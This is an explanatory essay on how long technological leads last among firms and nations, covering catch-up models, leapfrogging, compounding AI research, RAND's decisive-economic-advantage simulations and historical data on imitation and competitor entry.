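# How long technological leads last among nations and firms in the age of advanced AI

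## What a technological lead is and how its length is measured

A technological lead is the ability to do or make something that rivals cannot yet do as well or as cheaply. The firm or country with the lead is the leader, those trying to catch it are followers, and the best performance anyone has reached at a given time is the frontier. Leaders can often charge more and sell more, and a country that leads in a military technology can make stronger threats. Most leads end. *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) traces a typical sequence in steel, where American firms dominated in the first half of the twentieth century, Japanese firms displaced them in the 1970s, and Korean firms have challenged the Japanese since the 1980s. It is much less clear how long a lead usually lasts, whether leads are getting shorter, and whether advanced AI will follow the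 old pattern.

### Firms and countries

For a firm, leading is different from being first. Business scholars call the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early "first-mover advantage," as in Lieberman's 2010 encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*. Many firms have led without it. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were all followers, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* points out, and Apple did not invent the personal computer. It is also hard to tell from data whether a pioneer succeeded because it was early or because it had the skills that let it be early, and Lieberman counts this among the reasons the research has never settled on an answer.

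A country leads when its firms do. Mowery and Nelson (1999), in the *Introduction* to a set of studies of seven industries, observed that in nearly all of them, at one time or another, firms in one or a few countries had better products, processes, organisation or marketing than firms elsewhere. Lee and Malerba think firms from the same country tend to rise together because they draw on the same universities, suppliers, banks and public policies. Sometimes a country's lead is one company's lead, as with steel in Korea or mid-sized aircraft in Brazil.

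When a country has several firms in an industry, one can lose its lead to another while the country stays ahead. Kang and Song (2017), in *Innovation and recurring shifts in industrial leadership*, describe how Japan took the market for interchangeable-lens cameras from Germany in the mid-1960s. In the late 2000s, Japanese latecomers and one Korean firm brought out mirrorless cameras and took most of the market from the established Japanese leaders. Lee and Malerba nevertheless class the Japanese camera industry as a case of persistent leadership.

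AI looks similar so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Within the United States, the lead has moved between firms. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and OpenAI retook the lead in December by less than a point. A country's lead therefore lasts at least as long as the lead of any one of its firms, and often much longer, so evidence that firms lose their positions quickly does not show that countries do.

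### Three measures of distance

A technological lead can be measured in at least three ways. The capability gap is the difference in performance between leader and follower at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing.

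Suppose two companies make batteries, and a single score measures how good a battery is. The leader reached 120 in 2022 and improves by 10 points a year, so it is at 140 in 2024. The follower is at 120 in 2024 and improves by 5 points a year. Then both speed up, the leader to 20 points a year and the follower to 15.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 140 | 180 |
| Follower's score | 120 | 150 |
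| Capability gap | 20 points | 30 points |
| Calendar lag | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Catch-up time at the follower's current pace | 4 years | 2 years |

The gap in points has grown by half, while both measures in years have shrunk, so one could truthfully report either that the follower is falling behind or that it is catching up. Neither figure in years predicts when the two will be level. At the 2026 speeds they never will be, because the leader gains five more points than the follower every year.

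Calendar lag and catch-up time are equal only if the follower would repeat the leader's steps at the leader's pace. Catch-up time is often shorter because copying is quicker than inventing, but it may be longer if the follower is short of money or skill. The same calendar lag also means a larger capability gap when the frontier is moving faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two before, so a lag of the same number of months now means a gap nearly twice as large.

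South Korean agencies regularly estimate how far the country is behind the leader in various technologies, both as a percentage of the leader's level and in years. Kim and Kim (2023), in *Technology Gap Prediction and Technology Catchup Strategy for High-Speed Rail Vehicles*, found it odd that Korea's level in high-speed trains rose from 76.7% to 79.9% of the leader's between 2014 and 2016, while the gap in years grew from 4.4 to 5.2. They were also puzzled that assessments repeatedly put the gap at four or five years, since they reasoned that if Korea was that far behind in 2010, it should have caught up by 2015.

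Part of the puzzle goes away once calendar lag and time to parity are kept apart: a follower that improves exactly as fast as the leader stays four years behind for ever. But Kim and Kim also had a fair complaint about method. The official approach assumed that every country climbs the same growth curve, and they objected that countries climb at different speeds. So they fitted a curve to Korea's own record. They used the Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then flattens as it nears a ceiling:

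Y = L · exp(−β · exp(−αt))

Here Y is the Korean level, L is the leader's level (fixed at 100), t is the year, and α and β are estimated from the data. The fitted curve reaches 95% of the leader's level in 2033, 17 years after the last assessment, and 100% in 2088, 72 years after it.

The 72-year figure is unreliable. A Gompertz curve never reaches its ceiling, and 2088 is only about when the fitted value rounds up to 100. Only three of the seven yearly data points are unaltered assessments; Kim and Kim filled in or replaced the rest. And since 100 means the leader's level in that year, the result is the time to parity with a moving leader, which differs from catch-up time. Still, the exercise shows how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of measure, with the same trains about five years, 17 years or 72 years behind.

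Figures for whole countries are even less reliable. The Korean science ministry's assessment for 2024 covered 136 technologies and drew on papers, patents and a survey of 1,180 experts, according to Chinascope's *South Korea Falls Further Behind China in Core Technology Race* (2026). Financial News' *The Widening Technology Gap Between South Korea and China* (2026) reports that the assessment put China at 86.8% of the American level and 2.1 years behind, and Korea at 82.8% and 2.8 years behind. Another official Korean survey, of 2,722 experts on industrial technology in 2023, put Korea only 0.9 years behind the United States, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Korean Industrial Technology Level 0.9 Years Behind the US*. The surveys covered different technologies and used different methods, so the difference between their results doesn't show that Korea fell two years further behind in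 a single year. A statement that a country is "three years behind" means little without knowing which technologies it covers and who made the estimate.

None of these measures shows how long a leader stays ahead. That is a matter of persistence, the degree to which those ahead in one period are still ahead in a later one. A narrow lead can persist for years if the leader keeps advancing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so the American lead has already lasted several times longer than seven months. A lead can also vanish faster than its width suggests. Chinascope reports that Korea was 0.9 years ahead of China in rechargeable batteries in 2022 and 0.2 years behind in 2024.

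### What wears a lead down and what protects it

Most leads erode through diffusion, the spread of a technology or of the knowledge behind it from those who have it to others. Followers take the product apart and imitate it. They read published research, hire the leader's staff, and sometimes steal designs. New rivals enter the market once someone else has shown that it can be profitable. Lieberman stresses how much the pioneer does that benefits everyone, such as funding the early research, teaching buyers what the product is for, and making the mistakes others learn from. A follower that waits until one design has won can skip much of that work.

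People carry much of the knowledge. Wright's *Can a Nation Learn?* (1999) follows Henry Leland, who began as an apprentice to a Massachusetts loom builder in 1863, moved to Samuel Colt's gun factory, then worked on sewing machines, and eventually founded the Cadillac Motor Car Company. Mechanics like Leland spread the best machine-shop methods of the day across American industry. In Wright's view, the learning belonged to a national network of such people and outlasted the firms that paid for it.

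A lead can also end because a new technology makes the old one irrelevant. Motorola pioneered the mobile phone but kept investing in analogue phones while digital standards spread, and Nokia took the market. Samsung and Apple later took it from Nokia with smartphones. Leaders sometimes stay with an old technology out of complacency, but it may also be a sensible choice that turns out badly, since Lee and Malerba note that new technologies are often costlier and less reliable at first. *Leapfrogging* formalizes this logic in an economic theory. The new method looks like a step down to a leader with long experience of the old one, while a follower with less experience and lower wages has good reason to try it.

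A follower can usually catch up with the leader, or nearly catch up, by imitation, but it needs something new to overtake. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes this point about AI laboratories that are short of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs). These laboratories can copy the leaders' innovations or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation), but they would need better algorithms and data of their own to have a chance of overtaking.

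Other factors keep followers out. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, sorts them into three groups: a technological edge from experience, patents and research; control of scarce inputs; and the costs customers face when they switch suppliers. Secrecy can also protect a lead, as can scale, because a big producer can spread the cost of research over more sales. Another barrier is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In Wright's account, British cotton spinners learned partly by being placed beside an experienced worker and partly by watching, so a rival could buy the same machine and still lack workers with the skill to run it.

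These protections vary a lot in strength. Lieberman says that patents work well in some industries and poorly in others, and that cornering inputs seldom gives a firm a large advantage. His judgement about inputs applies to firms in ordinary markets, not to a government that can forbid an input's sale. Fast technical change tends to weaken the technological edge. *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) reports that several studies agree that early entrants struggle to keep their advantage when technology moves quickly, because latecomers start with the newer version.

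Technological change in AI need not make leads short, because the leader may produce the change itself. Lee and Malerba point to Samsung, which has dominated memory chips since the late 1990s by developing new generations of chip itself. They think a leader is more likely to keep its lead this way where each generation builds on the last and entry is expensive. Both conditions seem to fit the largest AI models fairly well, though this is an argument by analogy.

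### Invention, production and use

A country can lead in inventing a technology, in producing it, or in using it, and the leader in one is often not the leader in the others. For decades, the United States was far ahead in manufacturing but well behind in basic science. Wright cites estimates that American manufacturing was about twice as productive as British or German manufacturing by 1869, but in 1940 the country still ranked a distant fourth in Nobel Prizes for physics and chemistry, behind Britain, Germany and France.

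Sales can also be a misleading measure. In NAND flash memory, the kind of chip that stores data in phones, Samsung overtook Toshiba as market leader. Shin (2015) could not easily tell whether Samsung had also taken the technological lead, because Toshiba seemed to have kept a comparable ability to develop new chips. Shin studied market leadership because it was easier to observe. Many researchers do the same, so much of the evidence on "leads" is about market share.

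Scholars disagree about which kind of lead matters most for national power. In the standard view, as Ding (2021) describes it in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, a country rises by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries and collecting the monopoly profits. Ding instead emphasizes how widely a country spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through its economy. On that view, a country with the best AI models in the world could gain less from AI than a rival that uses slightly worse models in every office and factory.

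### What depends on the answer

How long a technological lead lasts affects whether it is worth taking risks to get one. A laboratory could release a powerful AI model six months sooner by cutting its safety tests short, or a government could develop one sooner by breaking off talks with a rival. If followers will catch up within a year or so anyway, it would be strange to run a large risk for such a brief advantage. But if an early lead grows, it could become lasting dominance, and the side that holds back may never recover. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how long a lead would last.

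Some expect convergence, meaning that the gaps between leaders and followers shrink. Nelson (1992), in *Policy Implications of Japan's Growing Technological Capabilities*, wrote that the convergence of the industrial nations' technological capabilities "was inevitable and will not be reversed." For AI, the argument is that methods leak, people move, and followers can buy or build most of what they need. Others expect divergence, with gaps growing, because a leader earns more and can spend more on research, and because an AI system, unlike a steel mill, can do some of the research that produces its successor. History offers some support for each view. Economists have built models in which technical change reinforces the position of leading nations, but *Leapfrogging* starts from the fact that leadership shifts from time to time.

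No single kind of evidence can settle how long technological leads last. Economic models come first because they show what would have to be true for a lead to shrink or grow. Business records, productivity and patent data, and figures on adoption and trade then show what has usually happened, and case histories help explain the exceptions. Direct evidence on AI consists of benchmark comparisons, studies of what closes the gaps, and market data and experiments on firms. It covers only a few years, so it is best read against the longer record. All this evidence is needed before it makes sense to ask what the length of a lead implies for rivalry or cooperation between great powers.

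## Economic models of when leads shrink and when they grow

Whether a lead shrinks or grows depends on how fast the leader advances, how fast the follower advances on its own, and how much the follower gains by learning from the leader. Economists have had a simple model of this since 1966. Most later models, including some about AI, add a term to that one or change one of its terms.

### The catch-up equation

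*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) uses the example of American farming to explain why some producers take up new techniques sooner than others. Better-educated farmers adopted useful innovations earlier, presumably because they could understand the farm journals and tell promising ideas from bad ones. A less educated farmer was wise to wait until a new technique had worked for someone else.

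In Nelson and Phelps's first model, the technology in use trails the best technology known by a fixed number of years, and education shortens the delay. They found this unrealistic, since people should adopt new techniques sooner when those techniques are more profitable. In their second model, practice therefore improves at a speed proportional to the gap between the technology in use and the best known. The further behind a producer is, the faster it improves, because it has more left to copy.

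Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied the idea to countries. The most productive country serves as the frontier, and followers also make some progress of their own. In simplified form, the capability gap G changes each year by:

change in G = a − b − dG

The leader's yearly growth is a, the growth the follower would manage alone is b, and the diffusion rate is d. If d is 1.2, a follower one point behind gains 1.2 points a year by learning from the leader. The gap, G, stops changing when this learning exactly offsets the follower's slower growth, at G = (a − b)/d.

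Suppose the leader gains 1.0 points a year, the follower would gain 0.4 alone, and d is 1.2. The gap settles at 0.6/1.2, or 0.5 points, which is a calendar lag of six months at the leader's pace. From then on the follower gains 0.4 points a year from its own work and 0.6 from learning, so it keeps pace but never catches up. If the leader starts 2 points ahead, the gap falls to about 0.95 after one year and 0.64 after two. It then levels off near 0.5, so extending the early trend would wrongly predict imminent parity.

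If both growth rates double, to 2.0 and 0.8, the gap doubles to one point. But the leader now covers a point in six months, so the lag is still six months. If the leader stopped, the follower would still need about nine months to catch up. This is longer than the lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows.

In this equation, no lead grows forever. Even if diffusion is weak, the gap eventually becomes large enough that the follower grows as fast as the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel doubted that this holds for every country, since technology far ahead of a country's own may be too hard to adopt. They compared the equation with a "logistic" version that caps how much the leader's technology can add to a follower's growth. In that version, a follower falls further behind forever if its own growth plus this maximum is less than the leader's growth.

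Benhabib and Spiegel estimated both versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found more support for the logistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per person in 1960 to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the threshold came from the same data, and they said themselves that it was no formal test. Countries could also escape the trap. By 1995, they found only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger below the updated threshold.

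Schooling at that level hardly limits a serious competitor in AI, but a shortage of chips or experienced engineers could limit one in the same way. A laboratory with too few of either may be unable to use a method even after reading exactly how it works.

### A lead that feeds on itself

So far, being ahead does nothing for the leader. Suppose instead that it speeds the leader up, perhaps because better products bring in more money for research. Let this add cG to the leader's growth:

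change in G = a − b − (d − c)G

If c is smaller than d, the gap still settles, but at the larger value (a − b)/(d − c). If c is larger than d, every increase in the gap adds more to the leader's speed than to the follower's, and the gap grows without limit. With the same numbers as before:

| c | Long-run gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 points | 7.5 months |
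| 0.9 | 2.0 points | about 8.5 months |
| 1.5 | grows without limit | levels off at about 9 months |

In the last row, the gap grows without limit, yet the follower is never more than about nine months behind. As the gap widens, the follower has more to copy and speeds up, but the leader also advances further and further in nine months. The average lag of seven months between Chinese and American AI models is therefore compatible with both a gap that will settle and one that will not, even if the lag stays steady.

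c covers only the help a leader gets *from being ahead*. An improvement that speeds up everybody's research raises a and b together. This widens the gap in points, as in the doubling example, but can't by itself make the gap run away.

### How a leader gets overtaken

In the catch-up equation, a follower can overtake the leader only by innovating faster, so that b exceeds a. Benhabib and Spiegel ask why any country would pay for research if it could wait for know-how to flow freely from the leader. They answer that imitation must cost something and innovation must bring some advantage, or no country would innovate.

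Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, modeled the product cycle. A rich "North" invents new products, and a poorer "South" learns to make each of them after a delay. Northern workers earn more because the South can't make the newest products yet. The North eventually loses every product to the South, but it keeps its lead as long as it keeps inventing. If invention slows or the South learns faster, the wage gap narrows.

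*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains reversals through the leapfrogging described earlier. A small example shows why the leader doesn't adopt the new technology. Suppose the leader's experienced workers earn $20 an hour and make 10 units an hour with the old method, so each unit costs $2 in wages. The follower's workers earn $10 an hour and make 4 units, so each unit costs $2.50. A new method then arrives with which anyone, experienced or not, can make 6 units an hour. Switching would raise the leader's wage cost per unit to $3.33 but cut the follower's to $1.67.

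The follower switches, undercuts the leader and starts to build up experience with the new method. If that method eventually yields 15 units an hour, the leader is stuck with the worse technology. The argument only works if experience with the old method is of little use in the new one, and if the follower's costs are low enough for it to make a profit while it is still learning. If a new way of training AI models still favoured developers with huge data centres and experienced staff, it would fail the first condition, and the leader would adopt it.

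A leader may also slow down on purpose. Pacheco-de-Almeida (2010), in *Erosion, time compression, and self-displacement of leaders in hypercompetitive environments*, models industries where rivals imitate and innovate so fast that no advantage lasts long. He finds that leaders in such industries often do best by renewing their advantages more slowly and accepting a higher risk of losing first place. He calls this self-displacement. Although the leader will soon need a new advantage, that one will be short-lived too, so it is worth less, and developing it faster costs more.

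In the catch-up equation, this means a high d lowers a. Fast diffusion would then shorten leads in two ways, by helping the follower and by discouraging the leader. The result comes from a theoretical model and numerical analysis of profit-seeking firms. A government that wants to be ahead for military reasons might speed up in the same position.

### Why an AI lead might compound

The runaway lead that people fear is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage," a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He described it as a technological and general superiority great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination." *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites two later arguments alongside Bostrom's. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that such an advantage could arise even if AI improves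 gradually, and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that one country could come to dominate simply by growing faster than the rest.

Growth alone could give one country most of the world's output. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce nine-tenths after about 14 years. No country has ever grown that fast for so long, so the argument needs a reason to expect such growth from AI.

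The usual reason to expect a lead in AI to grow is that AI can do AI research. Suppose AI systems do all of it, and software that is twice as good does the research twice as fast. The first doubling of quality took six months. The second will need more work, because researchers have already used the easy ideas. If it needs one and a half times as much work, it takes four and a half months, the next takes under three and a half, and progress keeps accelerating. If it needs three times as much work, it takes nine months and progress slows down. So progress accelerates only if AI's research speed grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. The research also needs chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't immediately produce more chips.

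In a 2025 analysis that Sytsma uses, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that recent software progress was equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. They thought it plausible that automating AI research would make this progress three to six times as fast, which would shorten the doubling time to between one and two months.

But fast progress produces a lasting lead only if the leader's research speeds up by more than the follower's. A company that uses its best model internally for a year before selling it gets a benefit its rivals lack. If it sells access immediately, competitors can use the model in their own research and may also train their own models on its outputs. If its methods leak, followers can speed up in the same way a few months later. How much AI speeds up research in practice, and how much of the benefit stays with the leader, are empirical questions.

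Kokotajlo's point holds even if the lag stays short. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the follower remains six months behind, the gap equals what used to be five years of progress. That might be enough to decide a military contest, even if the follower would have caught up later.

### Why an AI lead might shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue the opposite in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Their argument relies on diminishing returns to compute and doesn't require followers to copy anything from the leader's models. They compare a developer whose training spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on each new model. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of computation worth 2.8 times as much.

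Multiplied together, these rates raise the meek developer's effective compute about fourfold a year and the frontier developer's about 14-fold. After ten years the frontier developer has more than 300,000 times as much. But Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by "loss," which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and loss falls ever more slowly as effective compute C rises:

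loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute takes the loss below 1.7. Since both developers approach the same floor, the difference between their losses must eventually vanish, but it grows first. With these figures, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. Under an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the peak comes at about ten years instead.

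Loss is an odd way to compare models, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that small differences in it can hide large differences in ability. They are also unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because such models are not just approaching the limits of human text. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from this kind of training. Their data on actual models was mixed. Cheap models at a fixed price were catching up with the best ones, but for models of a fixed size the gap looked constant or growing.

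The same three researchers and two colleagues made the conclusion much more conditional in a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap stays open or widens unless the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which hardly rises at all.

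The gap between two AI models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a task has separate steps, and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. A model's "task horizon" here is the number of steps it can complete half the time.

| | Follower, now | Leader, now | Follower, later | Leader, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 90% | 99% | 99% | 99.99% |
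| Task horizon, in steps | 69 | 693 | 693 | 69,315 |

The leader's advantage shrinks from nine percentage points to one on short tasks but grows from tenfold to a hundredfold on long ones. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. The engineer who checks the AI's code every few hours will eventually find the cheap model as good as the expensive one, while the engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep paying for the best model available.

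The distinction between fixed thresholds and contests is probably the most useful result in the theoretical literature on AI leads, because it shows how both those who expect followers to catch up and those who expect the leader to keep its advantage could be right. Planning a particular cyberattack requires a fixed level of capability, which followers will reach later. Success in a contest between attackers and defenders depends on their relative capability. If the winner takes all, the leader may collect the whole prize even when the scores have nearly converged.

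Fogelson and colleagues assume that better chips and algorithms reach everyone, though they note that a leading company may keep some of its discoveries secret. Developers still converge eventually if some progress is shared, but this could take a very long time. In the original example, the meek developer waits twenty years for the gap to become negligible, which is too long to reassure a government worried about a rival's weapons.

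### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma's report combines diffusion and self-reinforcement in one model. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which economic feedback makes an early lead grow until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance. The definition concerns income, so a country could have such an advantage without being able, or wanting, to coerce anyone.

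The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and follows the gaps between them. The technology gap x is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap z is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap h is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run it. All are logarithms, so equal steps stand for equal multiples. Together with the gap in ordinary capital, k, the first two determine the income gap y:

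y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

The three main gaps then change as follows:

- change in x = φ + λx·x + β·z
- change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)
- change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The first equation adds the term β·z to the catch-up equation, to represent what the leader learns from using AI on a larger scale. As before, φ is the leader's initial head start, like a − b, and λx is the net effect of the gap on itself, like c − d. If λx is negative, diffusion narrows the technology lead on balance, and if it is positive, the lead feeds itself. In the second equation, ρ measures how much better technology encourages use, and the last term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. In that case h also replaces z in the first equation, because the leader learns only from the systems it can run. In the third equation, μ measures how much of a higher income goes into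 hardware. The head starts φ, ξ and ψ fade after a few months or years, and what happens next depends on the feedback.

Sytsma works through four cases, according to whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The gap grows if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | The gap grows if income buys hardware fast enough to loosen the bottleneck |
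| **Slow investment** | Same condition, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware and capital build on one another with delays |

A lead can keep growing in any of the four, by three routes. The first is self-reinforcing progress at the frontier, where λx is positive because better AI helps to build better AI. The second is what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which wider use produces data that improve the technology, and the improvement leads to wider use. When hardware is plentiful, this loop outweighs diffusion if β·ρ is greater than λx·λz. If both gaps would otherwise fade at 20% a year, the threshold is 0.04, so values of β and ρ just above 0.2 are enough.

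The last way a lead can grow is through hardware. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but later becomes a barrier for the poorer follower, which can't afford the hardware it needs to catch up. Both this loop and the flywheel can work even while the technology is leaking to the follower.

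Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In between 39% and 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. This requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Around 20% of runs converged, and the rest diverged more slowly.

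A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed the share of runs that converged. In this model, the feedback determines whether the gap shrinks or grows, and the initial lead mostly determines how much it changes in 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing frontier progress. Hardware reinvestment accounted for 80 of the others. The flywheel accounted for only two, because a growing flywheel usually runs short of hardware. According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years through accumulation alone.

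Sytsma also let the follower act against the leader once the leader was five times as rich. A strong policy of "full-stack denial," which slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the accumulation cases but in only about 12% of the cases with self-reinforcing progress. Sytsma concludes that an early response generally works better than a stronger one later. The benefit of acting early was clearest in the cases with self-reinforcing progress. In the accumulation cases, which number only about 80, strong denial worked almost equally well across the earlier starting points.

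The headline percentages depend partly on Sytsma's modeling choices, so they are weaker evidence about the world than they seem. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive λx, meaning that frontier progress was self-reinforcing from the outset. Under his own stability conditions, all of these runs count as divergent. Roughly 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the runs where diffusion outweighed self-reinforcement. For someone who thinks λx is almost certainly negative, the simulations are therefore evidence that extreme dominance is unlikely. The 96% figure has a similar problem, because Sytsma put every run with a positive λx into that group even if the other loops caused much of the divergence.

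The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates and takes a fourfold speed-up of software progress. He assumes that half of software progress matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives 0.53. But this figure is the leader's extra growth each year, so it belongs in the catch-up equation as part of a, which makes the gap larger but doesn't make it grow without limit. Sytsma uses it as λx, which multiplies the gap. That would be right only if the leader's research kept speeding up as its lead grew, which the calculation doesn't show.

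Sytsma treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, which is far from true of today's economy, but this assumption matters less than one might expect. When he relaxes it in an appendix, the continued need for people in production dampens the effect of deployment gaps on income, though a runaway lead remains possible. A more serious limitation is that the model has only two blocs. It leaves out allies who share technology, third countries that buy from both sides, and trade through which the follower could benefit from the leader's AI. Sytsma also assumes that the AI works as intended and stays under control.

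The assumption that the equations are linear may matter most. Sytsma notes that if followers learn proportionally faster when they are further behind, a gap that would otherwise grow for ever stops at some very large but finite size. Benhabib and Spiegel's evidence on countries suggests the opposite, that learning gets harder as the gap widens. If AI followers resemble the countries that lacked schooling in 1960, a large enough lead could become permanent even without self-reinforcement, because the follower can no longer use what it sees.

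## Business records on how fast rivals arrive and how long high profits last

In the catch-up equation, the diffusion rate strongly affects how far behind a follower stays. Nobody can observe that rate directly, but business records give two rough indications of it: how long a firm has a new market to itself, and how long unusually high profits last. Some of these records cover many decades, so researchers have also used them to check whether leads are getting shorter. Rivals now arrive much sooner than they did a century ago, but researchers disagree about whether high profits also disappear sooner, partly because they measure the persistence of profits differently.

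### The wait before competitors enter

The longest comparison is *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001). It covers 46 major product innovations in the United States and measures the time from each product's commercial introduction to when later competitors began to enter. That time averaged almost 33 years for products introduced around 1900 and 3.4 years for those introduced between 1967 and 1986.

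Agarwal and Gort concluded that the wait before rivals arrived shrank over the century mainly because knowledge and skills came to move more easily between firms, which reduced the cost advantage of being first. Markets also grew, which helped later entrants.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Forty-six products over a century is only about nine per twenty years, so a single product that went unchallenged for decades can raise an average a lot. There was also less time to observe long waits for recent products, since a paper published in 2001 could not record a 33-year wait for a product launched in 1980. Both problems may exaggerate the fall, but they seem unlikely to explain all of a nearly tenfold drop. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites a 2003 study by Vakratsas and colleagues that also found followers entering faster in newer product categories.

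The innovations studied end in 1986, so most of this acceleration happened before the internet. We can't tell from these figures whether the wait has shortened further since then, but at 3.4 years it had little room for another fall of that size.

### What imitation costs

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes how he and his colleagues measured the money and time firms save by copying a rival's product. They collected data on 48 new products from firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They counted everything an imitator spent between starting its own research and launching its product, including the cost of the factory and of getting round any patent. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates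 for the other 14.

Suppose a company needs five years to get from its first research to a finished product. At the average ratio, a rival that starts on launch day would follow three and a half years later. But rivals often hear about a project before launch. In 1985, using data from 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. A rival that heard about the five-year project after 18 months and then needed three and a half years would launch at the same time as the original company. That would be unusually quick, since the rival would have no finished product to take apart, but it shows that the gap between launches can be much shorter than the time imitation takes.

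Knowing how something works is also different from being able to build on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how quickly ideas spread between firms. The most common delay was 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for science. A firm usually cites an idea only after producing related work of its own, which would explain why these delays are several times longer than the one in Mansfield's data.

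Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of Mansfield's products, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the original innovation or longer than it. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent. Often the innovator had tacit knowledge from long experience in the field, which rivals could not find in its patents. If the same ratios held for an AI model that took a year to develop, a rival starting on the day of its release would need about eight months on average, though less than five months or more than a year would not be surprising.

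Patents usually made little difference. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, but by about 30% for prescription drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A patent would have made two of the unpatented products easier to imitate, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

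Firms brought out new products anyway, mostly because, according to Mansfield, they expected to make enough money even if imitators appeared within a few years. A short lead can therefore be well worth having, even for a firm that knows rivals will catch up. Mansfield's data come from one period, so they can't show whether imitation has become faster.

### From the first rival to a new leader

A lead can continue after a rival arrives. Money-market funds are easy to copy, yet a 1998 study by Richard Makadok found that the first fund of a given kind had an average market share of 29.2%, against 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) compared surviving brands in 34 categories of everyday consumer goods and found that pioneers had a bigger advantage when they had been alone in the market for longer. Second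 entrants took more than two decades to eliminate that advantage, and later entrants were still behind.

If a rival arrives after three years and needs another twenty to catch up, the wait before entry is only a small part of the lead. Rivals can also start arriving sooner even as an industry's biggest firms take a growing share of sales.

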